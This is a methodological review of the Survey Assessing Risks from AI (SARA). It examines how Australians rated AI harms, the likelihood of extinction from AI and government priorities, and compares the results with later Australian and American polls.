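# The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA): how Australians rate the risks of AI

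## How the survey was made in early 2024

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) asks Australian adults which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) worry them, how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction, and what they want the Australian government to put first. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jess Graham, researchers at the University of Queensland, ran the first round with 1,141 people in January and February 2024. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported on a second round of 933 people, SARA 2025.

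The best-known figure from the 2024 wave is in the title of the team's article for the general public, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024). How far readers can rely on this figure depends on who answered, how the team used their answers to estimate the views of the whole country, and what kind of question the team asked.

### The makers, the money and the moment

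Saeri, Noetel and their colleague Peter Slattery founded Ready Research in 2019 as a volunteer group of behaviour scientists. The group says it uses psychology to help people make important decisions, improve global health and reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Noetel leads its academic arm at the University of Queensland. The survey took about two weeks of full-time work for three people, which is small by academic standards.

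The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank catastrophe from AI among the world's most pressing problems. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, the fund helps projects get talent, capital and knowledge if they apply the movement's principles. Noetel chairs Effective Altruism Australia and describes his mission as reducing the worst risks from advanced AI. Later in 2024, all three makers of SARA worked on *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a public database that collects and sorts the risks named in other people's frameworks.

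The people who wrote the questionnaire already thought that extreme risks from AI mattered. That is a reason to look closely at which questions they asked and how they worded them, though not to distrust their counting.

The SARA team wanted evidence that governments and companies could act on. In early 2024, the Australian government was deciding how to regulate AI. It had consulted the public from June to August 2023 and received over 500 submissions. It published its interim response on 17 January 2024, and SARA's fieldwork began the next day. The university's ethics approval for SARA has a 2023 number, so the team was preparing the survey before the response came out and probably did not write the questions as a reply to it. But the timing let the team compare the public's answers with the government's new plan.

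The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) says that many uses of AI need no new rules, but that existing law probably does not do enough to prevent harm from the others. For familiar harms, the government pointed to work already under way on privacy reform, a review of the Online Safety Act 2021, and new laws on misinformation and disinformation. For high-risk settings, where harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, it committed to considering mandatory safeguards, through either changes to existing laws or a new one. These might require testing before and after release, public reporting on what a system can and cannot do, and named people responsible for safety. The government's earlier discussion paper gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples of high risk.

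The government accepted that it needed to consider specific obligations for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It also planned to work with other countries on testing, since Australian products can contain models built by foreign companies.

Only three steps were to begin immediately. The National AI Centre would write a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry, the industry department would explore voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on further safeguards. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, stressed that low-risk uses, which are the vast majority, should continue largely unhindered.

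Noetel and colleagues called this plan targeted and voluntary, and contrasted it with the regulation-first approach they found Australians favoured. That description fits the plan's three immediate steps but is less fair to the rest, because the government had raised mandatory safeguards as an option without committing to them. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, the government opened a second consultation on 5 September 2024, proposing ten mandatory safeguards, and this time acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm.

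### Who answered

Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, 1,141 adults living in Australia filled in the questionnaire on Qualtrics, a web survey platform. They came from the online panel of the Online Research Unit, an Australian research firm that the Australian National University later used for its election surveys. An online panel is a group of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a tiny reward. The Social Research Centre's *Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods* (2024) put the reward on one Australian panel at about $1 per completed survey, probably in points towards gift vouchers.

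The team used quota sampling, recruiting until the sample held set numbers of people from each gender, age group, and state or territory. They called SARA nationally representative in the sense that its sample resembled the country on these characteristics. It was not a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, because people who had never joined the panel could not be selected.

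### From 1,141 answers to an estimate for Australia

The team used multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), a three-step procedure, to correct imbalances that the quotas left in the sample.

1. Divide the adult population into types of person, and look up in the census how many people belong to each type. SARA used the 2021 census and four characteristics: sex, age, state or territory, and education. "Women of 35 to 44 in Victoria with a university degree" would be one type.
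2. Estimate with a statistical model how each type would answer. This is the multilevel regression.
3. Average the estimates, counting each type in proportion to its size in the census. This is the poststratification.

The second step uses a model because there are so few respondents of each type. Suppose a survey uses two sexes, five age bands, eight states and territories, and four levels of education. That makes 320 types, so 1,141 people would average fewer than four per type, and some types would have nobody. A raw percentage from three people is nearly useless, so the model also uses answers from people of similar types. Its estimate for older Tasmanian men without a degree draws on other Tasmanians, other older men and other people without degrees. The fewer people in a group, the more the model pulls that group's result towards the general average.

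The third step is simple arithmetic. If $N_j$ is the number of people of type $j$ in the population and $\hat\theta_j$ is the model's estimate of the share of them who would say yes, the national estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

that is, each group's size times its estimated answer, added up and divided by the total population.

An invented example shows how weighting works. A country has 10 million adults, 3 million with a degree and 7 million without. In a survey of 500 people from each group, 60% of the graduates and 80% of the others agree with a statement. The raw result is 70%, but graduates make up half of the sample and only 30% of the country's adults. Weighting the groups by their true sizes gives (3 × 60% + 7 × 80%) ÷ 10 = 74%.

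The adjustment in SARA probably corrected mainly for education, since it was the only one of the four characteristics without a quota.

### How far off the figures could be

Chance alone would make any sample of 1,141 people differ a little from the country. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a share $p$ among $n$ people is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 80% of 1,141 people,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1141}} \approx 0.023$$

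or about 2.3 percentage points either way. If someone drew such samples over and over, an interval of this width around each result would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. The margin is widest, at 2.9 points, when opinion splits evenly. It also grows quickly for subgroups: for 80% of 100 people it is nearly 8 points.

SARA's sample was not random, so 2.3 points is best read as a minimum. Adjusting an unbalanced sample makes the estimates less precise, because a few people's answers have to represent many. For an Australian online-panel poll of 5,007 people in July 2025, YouGov's *Short Methodology Statement* (2025) lists an effective sample size of 2,922 after weighting, meaning the weighted answers held about as much information as a random sample of that size. If SARA lost the same proportion, its 1,141 people would count as roughly 670, and the margin on 80% would be about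 3 points. The intervals from MRP come from the model itself and may differ, but this is a fair guide to their rough size.

Neither the margin of error nor MRP accounts for a more serious problem. MRP assumes that, within a type, the people who answered resemble those who did not. But a 50-year-old woman in Perth with a diploma who answers surveys for a dollar's worth of points may differ from her neighbour of the same age and education who would never take one. She may spend more time online, have tried more AI tools, or have more patience with hypothetical questions. It isn't obvious how this would affect answers about AI, since familiarity might make people calmer about it or more alarmed.

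Suppose that in the invented country, 80% of panel members without a degree agree, as before, but only 70% of all adults without a degree do, while the graduates on the panel are typical of graduates nationally. The true national figure is then 67%, so the raw result of 70% was 3 points too high and the adjusted result of 74% is 7 points too high. The adjustment increased the error because it gave more weight to the group that the panel misrepresented.

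*Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)* (Pennay, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) compared eight parallel surveys of Australian adults, four of which used online panels that people join by choice. Those panels were cheaper and quicker but generally less accurate than the surveys that used random samples, though sometimes only slightly, and the gap may have narrowed in recent years. Weighting sometimes made the panels' bias worse. The Social Research Centre, which initiated the study and paid for most of it, owns one of the random-sample panels compared, so it had an interest in the result. This kind of test also needs a trusted benchmark, and there is no official count of how many Australians fear AI.

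Differences between panel members and everyone else matter most where SARA's results are close. They could easily produce a gap of three or four points between two items on a list, but they would have to be enormous to turn a true minority into 80%.

### Four kinds of question

Sampling is only half of the matter. SARA's results rest on four different tasks that the team set its respondents:

- **Concern.** People rated how concerned they were about each of 14 possible bad outcomes from AI.
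- **Likelihood.** People judged how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction in the next 50 years, on a scale of words that included "moderately likely".
- **Agreement.** People said whether they agreed with a statement. The 80% in the article's title comes from one of these, based on a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023 and many AI researchers signed. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
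- **Choice.** People picked their top three priorities for the Australian government from a list of possible actions.

Percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable. A respondent might think there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone within 50 years. She finds 2% horrifying, so she says she is very concerned and agrees that preventing it should be a global priority. Asked how likely it is, she says unlikely. Asked for her top three government actions, she picks ones on job losses, privacy and scams, because she thinks the Australian government can do something about those. Her answers are consistent, but if everyone surveyed were like her, 100% would be very concerned about extinction, 100% would call preventing it a global priority, 0% would think it even moderately likely and 0% would put it in their top three.

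Concern is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it combines how probable an outcome seems, how bad it would be, and perhaps how much it would affect the respondent personally. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) measured the first two separately in an American survey from October 2023. Experts and voters rated 18 risks from AI, giving each a likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100% and an impact on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Unlike a concern rating alone, these data can show whether people worry about a risk because they expect it or because it would be terrible.

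Someone can agree that AI is a global priority and agree just as readily about antibiotics, asteroids and the ozone layer. Choosing a top three forces a trade-off, so the percentages are lower. If everyone picks exactly three actions, the shares add up to 300% however strongly people feel, so on a list of 12 (an invented number) the average action gets 25%. An action that 30% of people chose would be popular on such a list, while 30% agreement with a statement would be low.

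All four tasks also name the risk for the respondent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has run large surveys on AI risk, points out that open questions, where people write down whatever comes to mind, prevent them from selecting dangers they hadn't heard of before the survey. When another group asked people in the United States and the Netherlands an open question about threats, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. The countries and question differ from SARA's, so these figures can't be used to correct its results, but they suggest that many people who express concern about a listed risk would not have raised it themselves.

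## The 2024 results: which harms from AI worried Australians most

The 2024 wave asked people how concerned they were about each of 14 possible bad outcomes from AI. Noetel and colleagues reported that people worried most about AI that is unsafe, untrustworthy and not aligned with human values. Four other outcomes ranked near the top: AI replacing human jobs, enabling cyber attacks, operating lethal autonomous weapons (which choose and attack targets without a human decision), and failing inside critical infrastructure such as power or transport. People worried least about AI-assisted surveillance and about bias and discrimination in decisions made with AI. The other outcomes, including misinformation, ranked in between.

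The four runners-up are safer to treat as a group than to rank second to fifth, because the team put job loss first among them in one summary and cyber attacks first in another. A ranking also doesn't show whether first and last place are four points apart or 40.

### The outcome at the top

The top-ranked item covers three qualities, so people could be very concerned about it for different reasons. One person might worry about safety because she pictures a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Another might worry about trust because she expects a company to tune its AI to sell her things. A third might fear loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against what people intend in ways that people cannot correct. The answers don't show which of these worries people had.

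The wording could also change the score enough to move this item from the top of a list to the bottom, even if people's opinions stayed the same. Suppose 50% of people worry about unsafe AI, 45% about untrustworthy AI and 30% about misaligned AI (invented numbers). If people say they are concerned when any of the three worries them, the combined item scores at least 50%, and could reach 100% if the groups overlap as little as possible. If they say so only when all three worry them, it scores at most 30%.

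The first item also has an advantage because it is so broad. A power grid failure caused by AI is a case of unsafe AI, so anyone worried about infrastructure has a reason to worry about the first item too. Its first place is decent evidence that Australians want AI to be safe and reliable, but weak evidence that they see loss of control as the greatest danger.

A later poll covered loss of control more directly. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults, which Talbot Mills Research ran online from 20 to 28 January 2026 with quotas for age, gender and region. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, commissioned the research. Calabrese (2026) presented the results for the foundation in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* and used them to argue for clear rules on AI. Like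 SARA, the poll has a sponsor with a view about what governments should do.

SARA asked people to rate their concern about 17 listed harms and to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words.

| Harm | Place in SARA, 2024 | Safe AI Campaign, 2026: very or moderately concerned | Safe AI Campaign, 2026: biggest risk in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Part of the first item | 68% | 10% |
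| Crime and cyber attacks | Near the top (cyber attacks) | 84% | 11% |
| Job loss | Near the top | 77% | 22% |
| Autonomous or AI weapons | Near the top | 77% | No separate category |
| Misinformation | Between the top group and the bottom | 84% | 15% |
| Surveillance | At the bottom | 82% (with data breaches) | 15% (with data breaches) |
| Bias | At the bottom | 81% (with unreliable outputs) | 2% |

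Loss of control came 16th of the 17 listed harms. But the item combined it with machine consciousness (AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it"), so people who fear uncontrollable AI but think machine consciousness is nonsense may not have known how to answer. The open question avoids this problem. Without being prompted, 10% named loss of control or misaligned AI, slightly more than named over-reliance on AI (8%) or its mistakes (6%). More people named jobs, misinformation or privacy.

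The surveys' wording is a more likely cause of the fall from first place to second-last than a change in opinion. The two surveys used different samples two years apart, and opinion may have changed in between, but a change that large seems unlikely, especially when AI became much more capable over those two years.

### Misuse

Misuse means harm that people do on purpose with AI. SARA's cyber attack item is a fairly clear measure of concern about misuse, because cyber attacks are deliberate. The team also gave biological weapons as an example of the misuse that worried people. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify because a respondent might fear either an army using them as intended or a weapon picking the wrong target.

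People can worry about cyber attacks in general without expecting to be victims. In *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026) cited SARA among surveys of large-scale harms and set out to measure how people saw their own risk. The Australian Institute of Criminology, where they work, runs a yearly survey of adult internet users. In July and August 2024, about six months after SARA, 6,292 of these users answered extra questions about AI. The institute recruited them by quota from a polling firm's panel and other panels, then weighted the answers to correct for the sample's high levels of education and internet use.

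About half of respondents (51.5%) were worried that someone would use AI to harm them, and 49.7% were worried about becoming a victim of a crime involving AI. Only 18.7% thought this was likely within the next 12 months. The share who agreed that a misuse of AI was likely to target them or someone they knew was 45.5% for location tracking, 44.5% for password cracking, 38.7% for criminals impersonating someone to get money or information from that person's contacts, and 38.5% for hacking with AI-written code.

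Voce and colleagues suspect that people overestimate their chance of becoming a victim, as they tend to with older kinds of crime. They also suggest that location tracking ranked first because so many people use map apps, and that some of this worry is about online monitoring in general. Still, the fears have some basis, since one in five respondents to the institute's main survey said that someone had compromised their financial accounts in the previous 12 months.

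This study also bears on whether people who join online panels, such as those in SARA's sample, are more or less worried about AI than everyone else. Among people who had used more than three kinds of AI app, 21.9% said they were not worried about AI harming them, against 15.0% to 16.7% of those who had used fewer or none. If panel members use more AI than other people, an online panel may slightly understate worry. The difference is small, though, and some people may avoid AI because they are worried about it, rather than worry less because they use it.

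*No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026), from the Australian National University, used a stronger sampling method. Its panel recruits members at random by phone and post, and lets people without internet access answer by phone. In July 2025, 6,049 adults rated how serious 15 threats to Australia would be over the next ten years. AI-enabled attacks ranked first, with 77% calling them a major or moderate threat, ahead of a severe economic crisis at 75%. Most respondents (67%) also said that the country was not prepared or only slightly prepared for such attacks. High concern about misuse is therefore not limited to panels that people join by choice.

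It is less clear what people understood by "AI-enabled attacks". The full item was the use of AI "to attack Australian people or businesses", and people in the university's focus groups took it to cover scams, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and disinformation. Some respondents may have been rating cyber crime in general. In February 2026 the university asked about a major cyber attack, without mentioning AI, and 78% called it a major or moderate threat. Mentioning AI may therefore have had very little effect on the ratings. But general worry about national security rose from 50% to 64% between the two surveys, so the share who saw a major cyber attack as a threat might have been lower in July.

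### Job loss

SARA respondents who worried about AI replacing human jobs may have feared for the country, their children or themselves. The Safe AI Campaign poll measured some of these fears separately. In that poll, 54% of all adults expected AI to replace more jobs than it creates, while 29% expected it to create about as many as it eliminates. Only 26% of the 1,336 people in paid work thought their own job was at risk, and 63% thought it wasn't.

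People aged 60 or over were the most likely to expect a net loss of jobs (67%, against 46% of people under 30), but among people in work, those under 30 were the most likely to fear for their own job (33%, against 13% of those aged 60 or over). Much of the concern about jobs is about other people's jobs, and SARA's item would have captured this as well as people's concern about their own.

Worry about jobs may have eased a little since then. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the share of people in the Safe AI Campaign polls who were concerned about job losses fell from 83% to 77%, and the share who named jobs as the biggest risk in their own words fell from 26% to 22%. Jobs were the most common answer to that open question both times. Of SARA's leading worries, job loss has the strongest evidence behind it, because people name it without being prompted.

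### Misinformation, and where experts differ

SARA and the later surveys differ most on misinformation. It was outside the leading group in SARA, but in January 2026 it shared first place with crime on the Safe AI Campaign list. Medcalf and colleagues found that 73% of Australians saw disinformation as a major or moderate threat in July 2025. Their item covered the deliberate spread of false information to mislead the public and did not mention AI, so the 73% also includes people worried about disinformation from newspapers, politicians or foreign governments.

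Events may have moved misinformation up the list. In the January 2026 poll, 59% of people said that in the past six months they had seen an image or video and weren't sure whether it was real or AI-generated. Far fewer would probably have said so in early 2024. But the criminology survey suggests that timing doesn't explain the whole difference. In mid-2024, 49.8% of its respondents already thought it common in Australia for people to make fake videos of public figures to manipulate opinion, the second-highest figure among 18 misuses. People can think something is common without worrying about it, but the result does show that the problem was familiar within months of SARA. The wording of SARA's item and the other items on the list may therefore also have lowered misinformation's ranking.

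Several groups of experts have given misinformation more prominence than SARA's respondents did. Medcalf and colleagues note that the World Economic Forum's global risks report for 2026 lists misinformation among the leading risks of the next few years. Voce and colleagues describe a British workshop, whose results were published in 2020, where people from police forces, government, industry and universities rated the threats from AI. The participants judged AI-written propaganda and fake videos of public officials to be among the most serious and most imminent threats.

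The largest expert exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), consulted 272 international experts in a Delphi study, in which a panel gives its judgements over several rounds and usually sees a summary of the group's answers before revising them. Its first three authors are the three people who made SARA, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. Across most risks, the experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. This fits with serious worry about misinformation, but it is a finding about which sectors are vulnerable and does not show that they ranked misinformation above other harms.

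The experts also had a different task from the public. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave probabilities for how severe the harm from each risk would be, whereas SARA's respondents gave a single rating of concern. Someone who is very worried about fake videos because she sees them every week need not disagree with an expert who rates the same risk as near certain but seldom catastrophic.

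By 2026, either the public had moved closer to the experts on misinformation or pollsters had started asking about it in a way that revealed existing worry. The remaining difference is between those experts and the Australians who answered SARA in early 2024.

### Surveillance and bias

Surveillance ranked near the bottom in SARA, but related worries score highly in almost every other survey. Location tracking ranked first in the criminology survey. In the Safe AI Campaign poll, 82% were concerned about data breaches and surveillance, and 78% about losing privacy to tools such as facial recognition in public places. In the 2025 wave of SARA, Noetel found that privacy was the most common reason people gave for not using AI, at 57%, compared with 32% for distrust of the companies that make it.

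These questions differ. "Surveillance" may bring to mind police cameras, which some people welcome, while "privacy" and "tracking" suggest a loss to the person answering. A reason for not using AI is also different from a fear about what AI will do to the country. But there is too much contrary evidence to conclude from SARA that Australians care little about being watched.

The low ranking of bias looks more reliable. In the Safe AI Campaign list, 81% of people were concerned about "unreliable or biased outputs", but someone could agree with that item because a chatbot had given them a wrong answer, without being concerned about bias. When people answered in their own words, only 2% named bias as the biggest risk. A national average can still hide strong concern among the people most likely to suffer from biased decisions, who are often minorities.

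### Did the government worry about the wrong risks?

Noetel and colleagues claimed that their results "reveal a gap" between the AI risks that the media and government focus on and those that Australians think most important. They welcomed the government's work on privacy, online safety and misinformation but argued that it missed the public's main worries, including cyber attacks, job loss, and AI that harms people through misuse or accident.

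None of the three steps that the government began immediately dealt directly with job loss or cyber attacks. Concern about jobs was evident even without a survey. Noetel and colleagues note that submissions to the government's consultation had raised inequality from AI-caused unemployment, along with biased decisions and misinformation.

But the claim is based on rank, and a low rank does not mean low concern. In the Safe AI Campaign results, 84% of people were worried about the top item of 17, and 66% about the bottom one, rising inequality. If SARA's answers were as close together, a government that chose privacy and misinformation over cyber attacks would have been only slightly out of step with the public.

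The item that worried Australians most in SARA also fits the government's plan better than the claim suggests. The mandatory safeguards the government was considering, such as testing before release, would have addressed unsafe and untrustworthy AI, two of the three qualities in that item. The team had good reason to complain that these safeguards were only under consideration, but that complaint is about how firmly the government acted rather than which risks it chose.

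In their article, Noetel and colleagues gave no count of news coverage, so the half of the claim about the media rests on their impression.

Later polls weaken the claim further, since misinformation and privacy now rank at or near the top of the public's concerns. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that in early 2024 Australians were at least as worried about jobs and cyber attacks as about the familiar online harms, and that the government's first steps did little about jobs or cyber attacks.

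### Support for AI overall

Despite these worries, more Australians supported the development of AI than opposed it. In the 2024 wave, about 4 in 10 supported it, 3 in 10 opposed it, and the rest did neither. About 4 in 10 expected AI to do more good than harm, and about the same share expected more harm than good.

Two years later the balance of opinion looked a little worse for AI, though the question was different. In the Safe AI Campaign poll, 46% said that the risks outweigh the benefits, 33% said the reverse and 21% were unsure. The campaign wrote in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks are greater, but 46% is not a majority. In the same poll, 48% called AI positive for society, so some of them must have thought that the risks outweigh the benefits or been unsure.

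Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 65% of Australians expected a range of benefits from AI, such as less time spent on dull tasks, even though trust in it was low. Experience with AI seems to matter. In the January 2026 poll, people who used AI were more likely to say that its benefits outweigh its risks (49%) than the reverse (34%), while among Australians aged 60 or over, 54% said the risks outweigh the benefits and only 19% said the reverse.

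## The 2024 results: how likely extinction seemed, and what government should put first

About 1 in 3 people in the 2024 wave thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI will cause human extinction within the next 50 years. A similar share opposed the development of AI. People also ranked AI as the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of pandemics and asteroid impacts.

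The ranking shows the order of the causes but not how much more likely respondents thought one was than another, and someone who thinks all five are extremely unlikely can still rank them. Some respondents may also have used "extinction" loosely. It means the death of every human, a much more extreme outcome than the collapse of civilisation or the death of billions. A person who ranks climate change near the top may be thinking of a ruined world with survivors, and may be thinking of AI in the same way.

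### What "moderately likely" means

Respondents chose from a scale of phrases, so the result counts the people who chose "moderately likely" or a stronger phrase and can't be converted into an average probability. Noetel and colleagues mention three large surveys in which most AI researchers saw at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". An Australian who put the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably choose "moderately likely", because a 1 in 20 chance of everyone dying is shockingly high, or a lower phrase, because there would be a 95% chance that it wouldn't happen. Someone who put the chance at 50% might also choose "moderately likely".

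Asking for a number solves this problem but creates others. Respondents to the American survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* used a percentage slider to estimate how likely AI was to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two". The slider started at 0 and moved in steps of one point, so a person who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to enter either zero or 1%, which is ten times her real estimate.

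Two American polls from 2026 suggest that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll ending in early June in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Industry figures had issued warnings shortly before the September poll, so opinion may have shifted over the summer. But a jump from 27% to two-thirds in under four months would be extraordinary, and it is much easier to call something a moderate risk than to call it likely.

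### Roy Morgan's yes-or-no question

The Australian polling company Roy Morgan has twice asked a simpler question, whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". In August 2023, 20% said yes, according to *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023). By October 2025 the share had risen to 25%, according to *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025).

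| | SARA, 2024 | Roy Morgan, 2023 | Roy Morgan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18 January to 5 February | 9 to 11 August | 2 to 4 October |
| Respondents | 1,141 adults | 1,481 people aged 16 or over | 3,543 people aged 18 or over |
| Method | Web questionnaire, online panel | Text message | Text message |
| Question | How likely AI is to cause human extinction | Whether AI "presents a risk" of it | Same as 2023 |
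| Period | 50 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Possible answers | Scale of words | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Result | About 1 in 3 at least "moderately likely" | 20% yes | 25% yes |

Roy Morgan ran the 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association that wants regulation to prevent several dangers from AI, including human extinction. The association's coordinator, Nik Samoylov, said the result showed that the government had no time to delay regulating AI or banning the development of dangerous systems. As with SARA, people who already worried about extreme risks helped produce the poll. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, said that one in five Australians thought there was "a real risk" of extinction, slightly stronger wording than the "risk" in the question.

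The partner doesn't explain the rise, because the company used the same question both times. The change in the minimum age doesn't explain it either. People of 16 and 17 make up only about 3% of Australians aged 16 or over, so even if all of them had said no in 2023, leaving them out would have raised the 20% by less than a point. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. For two random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, or a little over 3 if weighting reduced the precision of these polls as much as it did for the 2025 YouGov poll.

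People's answers about extinction were closely related to their general view of AI. In 2023, 28% of those who said AI creates more problems than it solves also saw a risk of extinction, compared with 10% of those who disagreed. Both polls asked about problems first and had people explain their answer in writing, which may have made some of them more pessimistic. By 2025, the share who thought AI creates more problems had grown from 57% to 65%. If the proportion seeing a risk of extinction had stayed at its 2023 level within each group, that growth would have raised the total by only about 1.4 points, so most of the 5-point rise must have another cause.

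The results for single states are much less reliable. Tasmania had the highest figure in 2023 (37%) and the lowest in 2025 (15%). About 2% of Australians live there, so the 2023 poll probably reached around 30 Tasmanians, which would give a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The 2025 differences by age are based on more people. Those aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to say yes (32%) and those aged 65 or over the least likely (21%), while men and women said yes at almost the same rate.

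These polls are a poor check on SARA, even though a quarter and a third are not far apart, because the same person could consistently give opposite answers to the two questions. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years may tell Roy Morgan that this is a risk, but answer in SARA that it is unlikely. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in about 2065 would say no to Roy Morgan and choose the top of SARA's scale.

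SARA's longer period should make its figure higher, because more can go wrong in 50 years than in 20. Roy Morgan's phrase "presents a risk" should raise that company's figure instead, since even a small chance is a risk. A yes-or-no question may also lead mildly worried people to say no when they would have chosen a middle option on a scale. Nobody has measured the size of these effects in Australia, so the polls neither confirm nor refute each other. The Roy Morgan polls are better evidence of a trend, because the company repeated its question word for word.

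### The 80% who called it a global priority

SARA's most quoted result comes from a different question, in which about 8 in 10 people agreed that preventing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. If only 1 in 3 thought extinction was at least moderately likely, nearly half of all Australians must have agreed with the statement while thinking extinction was less likely than that.

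The statement closely follows the one-sentence statement the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center's statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

In their article for the general public, Noetel and colleagues instead described the danger to prevent as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and the priority as "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. A catastrophic outcome is harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, so the term covers much more than extinction. "On par with" also suggests equal importance, but someone can consider AI a priority alongside nuclear war and still think nuclear war matters more. The team's research briefing uses the extinction wording, so the 80% is best read as agreement about extinction. The figure for catastrophic risks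 might well be higher, because people who find extinction far-fetched can still want governments to prevent smaller disasters.

Other pollsters have used the Center's sentence, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two such surveys. In July 2023, YouGov put the sentence to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. Harvard students differ from the general public in many ways, and from Australians in more, but their answers show that people don't automatically agree with the sentence. The 70% agreement among American voters also makes it less likely that something peculiar to SARA's questionnaire produced the 80%.

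### The government's top three

The team also asked people to choose three priorities for the Australian government from a list of actions on AI. "Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. At least 1 in 4 people chose each of these five others:

- requiring audits to make sure that AI models are safe before release
- making AI companies liable for harms
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
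- reducing job losses from AI
- making sure people know when AI has produced what they are looking at

This result is separate from the 80%, although the two are easily confused. Preventing extinction was its own option on the list, and it was not the top choice.

The most popular option was the broadest of those six. It covers extinction, but also lesser dangers such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a self-driving car that misses a red light, so people could choose it without thinking about mass deaths. Some people who feared extinction may have chosen both this option and the one about extinction, while others may have felt that the broad one was enough. The number who chose the extinction option therefore probably understates how many people wanted the government to prevent extinction. We can't correct for this using the number who chose the broad option, because it may include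 people who weren't thinking about extinction.

The list also mixed goals with methods. Safety audits are one way to prevent dangerous outcomes, and liability gives companies a reason to prevent them. A respondent who cared only about catastrophe could have used all three choices on the broad option, audits and liability, leaving out extinction itself, and so could one who cared mainly about biased or faulty products. The results are better evidence that Australians wanted the government to make AI safe than that they wanted it to concentrate on the most extreme risks.

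Every option was about AI, so SARA did not show how Australians rank AI against health, housing or defence. In the American poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, so at least three-quarters of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Australians might answer differently. The Australian National University's survey of July 2025 did compare AI with other national threats, and Startup Daily noted that 40% called AI-enabled attacks a "major" threat, against 38% for climate change. But respondents rated each threat separately and did not have to choose between priorities such as an AI regulator and a hospital.

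Noetel and colleagues also wrote that Australians would rather the government prevent dangerous and catastrophic outcomes than focus on "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone", which fits the ranking. But if this claim comes from the list of priorities, it compares how many people chose each option, and some may have wanted both.

### A regulator, a pause and a leading role

The article reports that 86% of respondents wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. Two-thirds supported a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up.

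Both questions made the policy sound attractive. The comparison with medicines is familiar and suggests that AI is the kind of product that needs approval. The question about a pause stated its purpose but not what drawbacks it might have for Australians, such as delayed medical research or business moving to countries that didn't pause. The answers still have value, especially at 86%, but support would probably fall if people had to consider these drawbacks.

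The team published two figures for public support for Australia taking a leading international role on AI. Its briefing says 8 in 10 people thought the country should lead the international development and governance of AI, while its newspaper article says 9 in 10 thought it should play a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI development. Rounding could explain the difference if the result was close to 85%. The descriptions also differ, since leading the development of AI is more ambitious than helping to regulate it.

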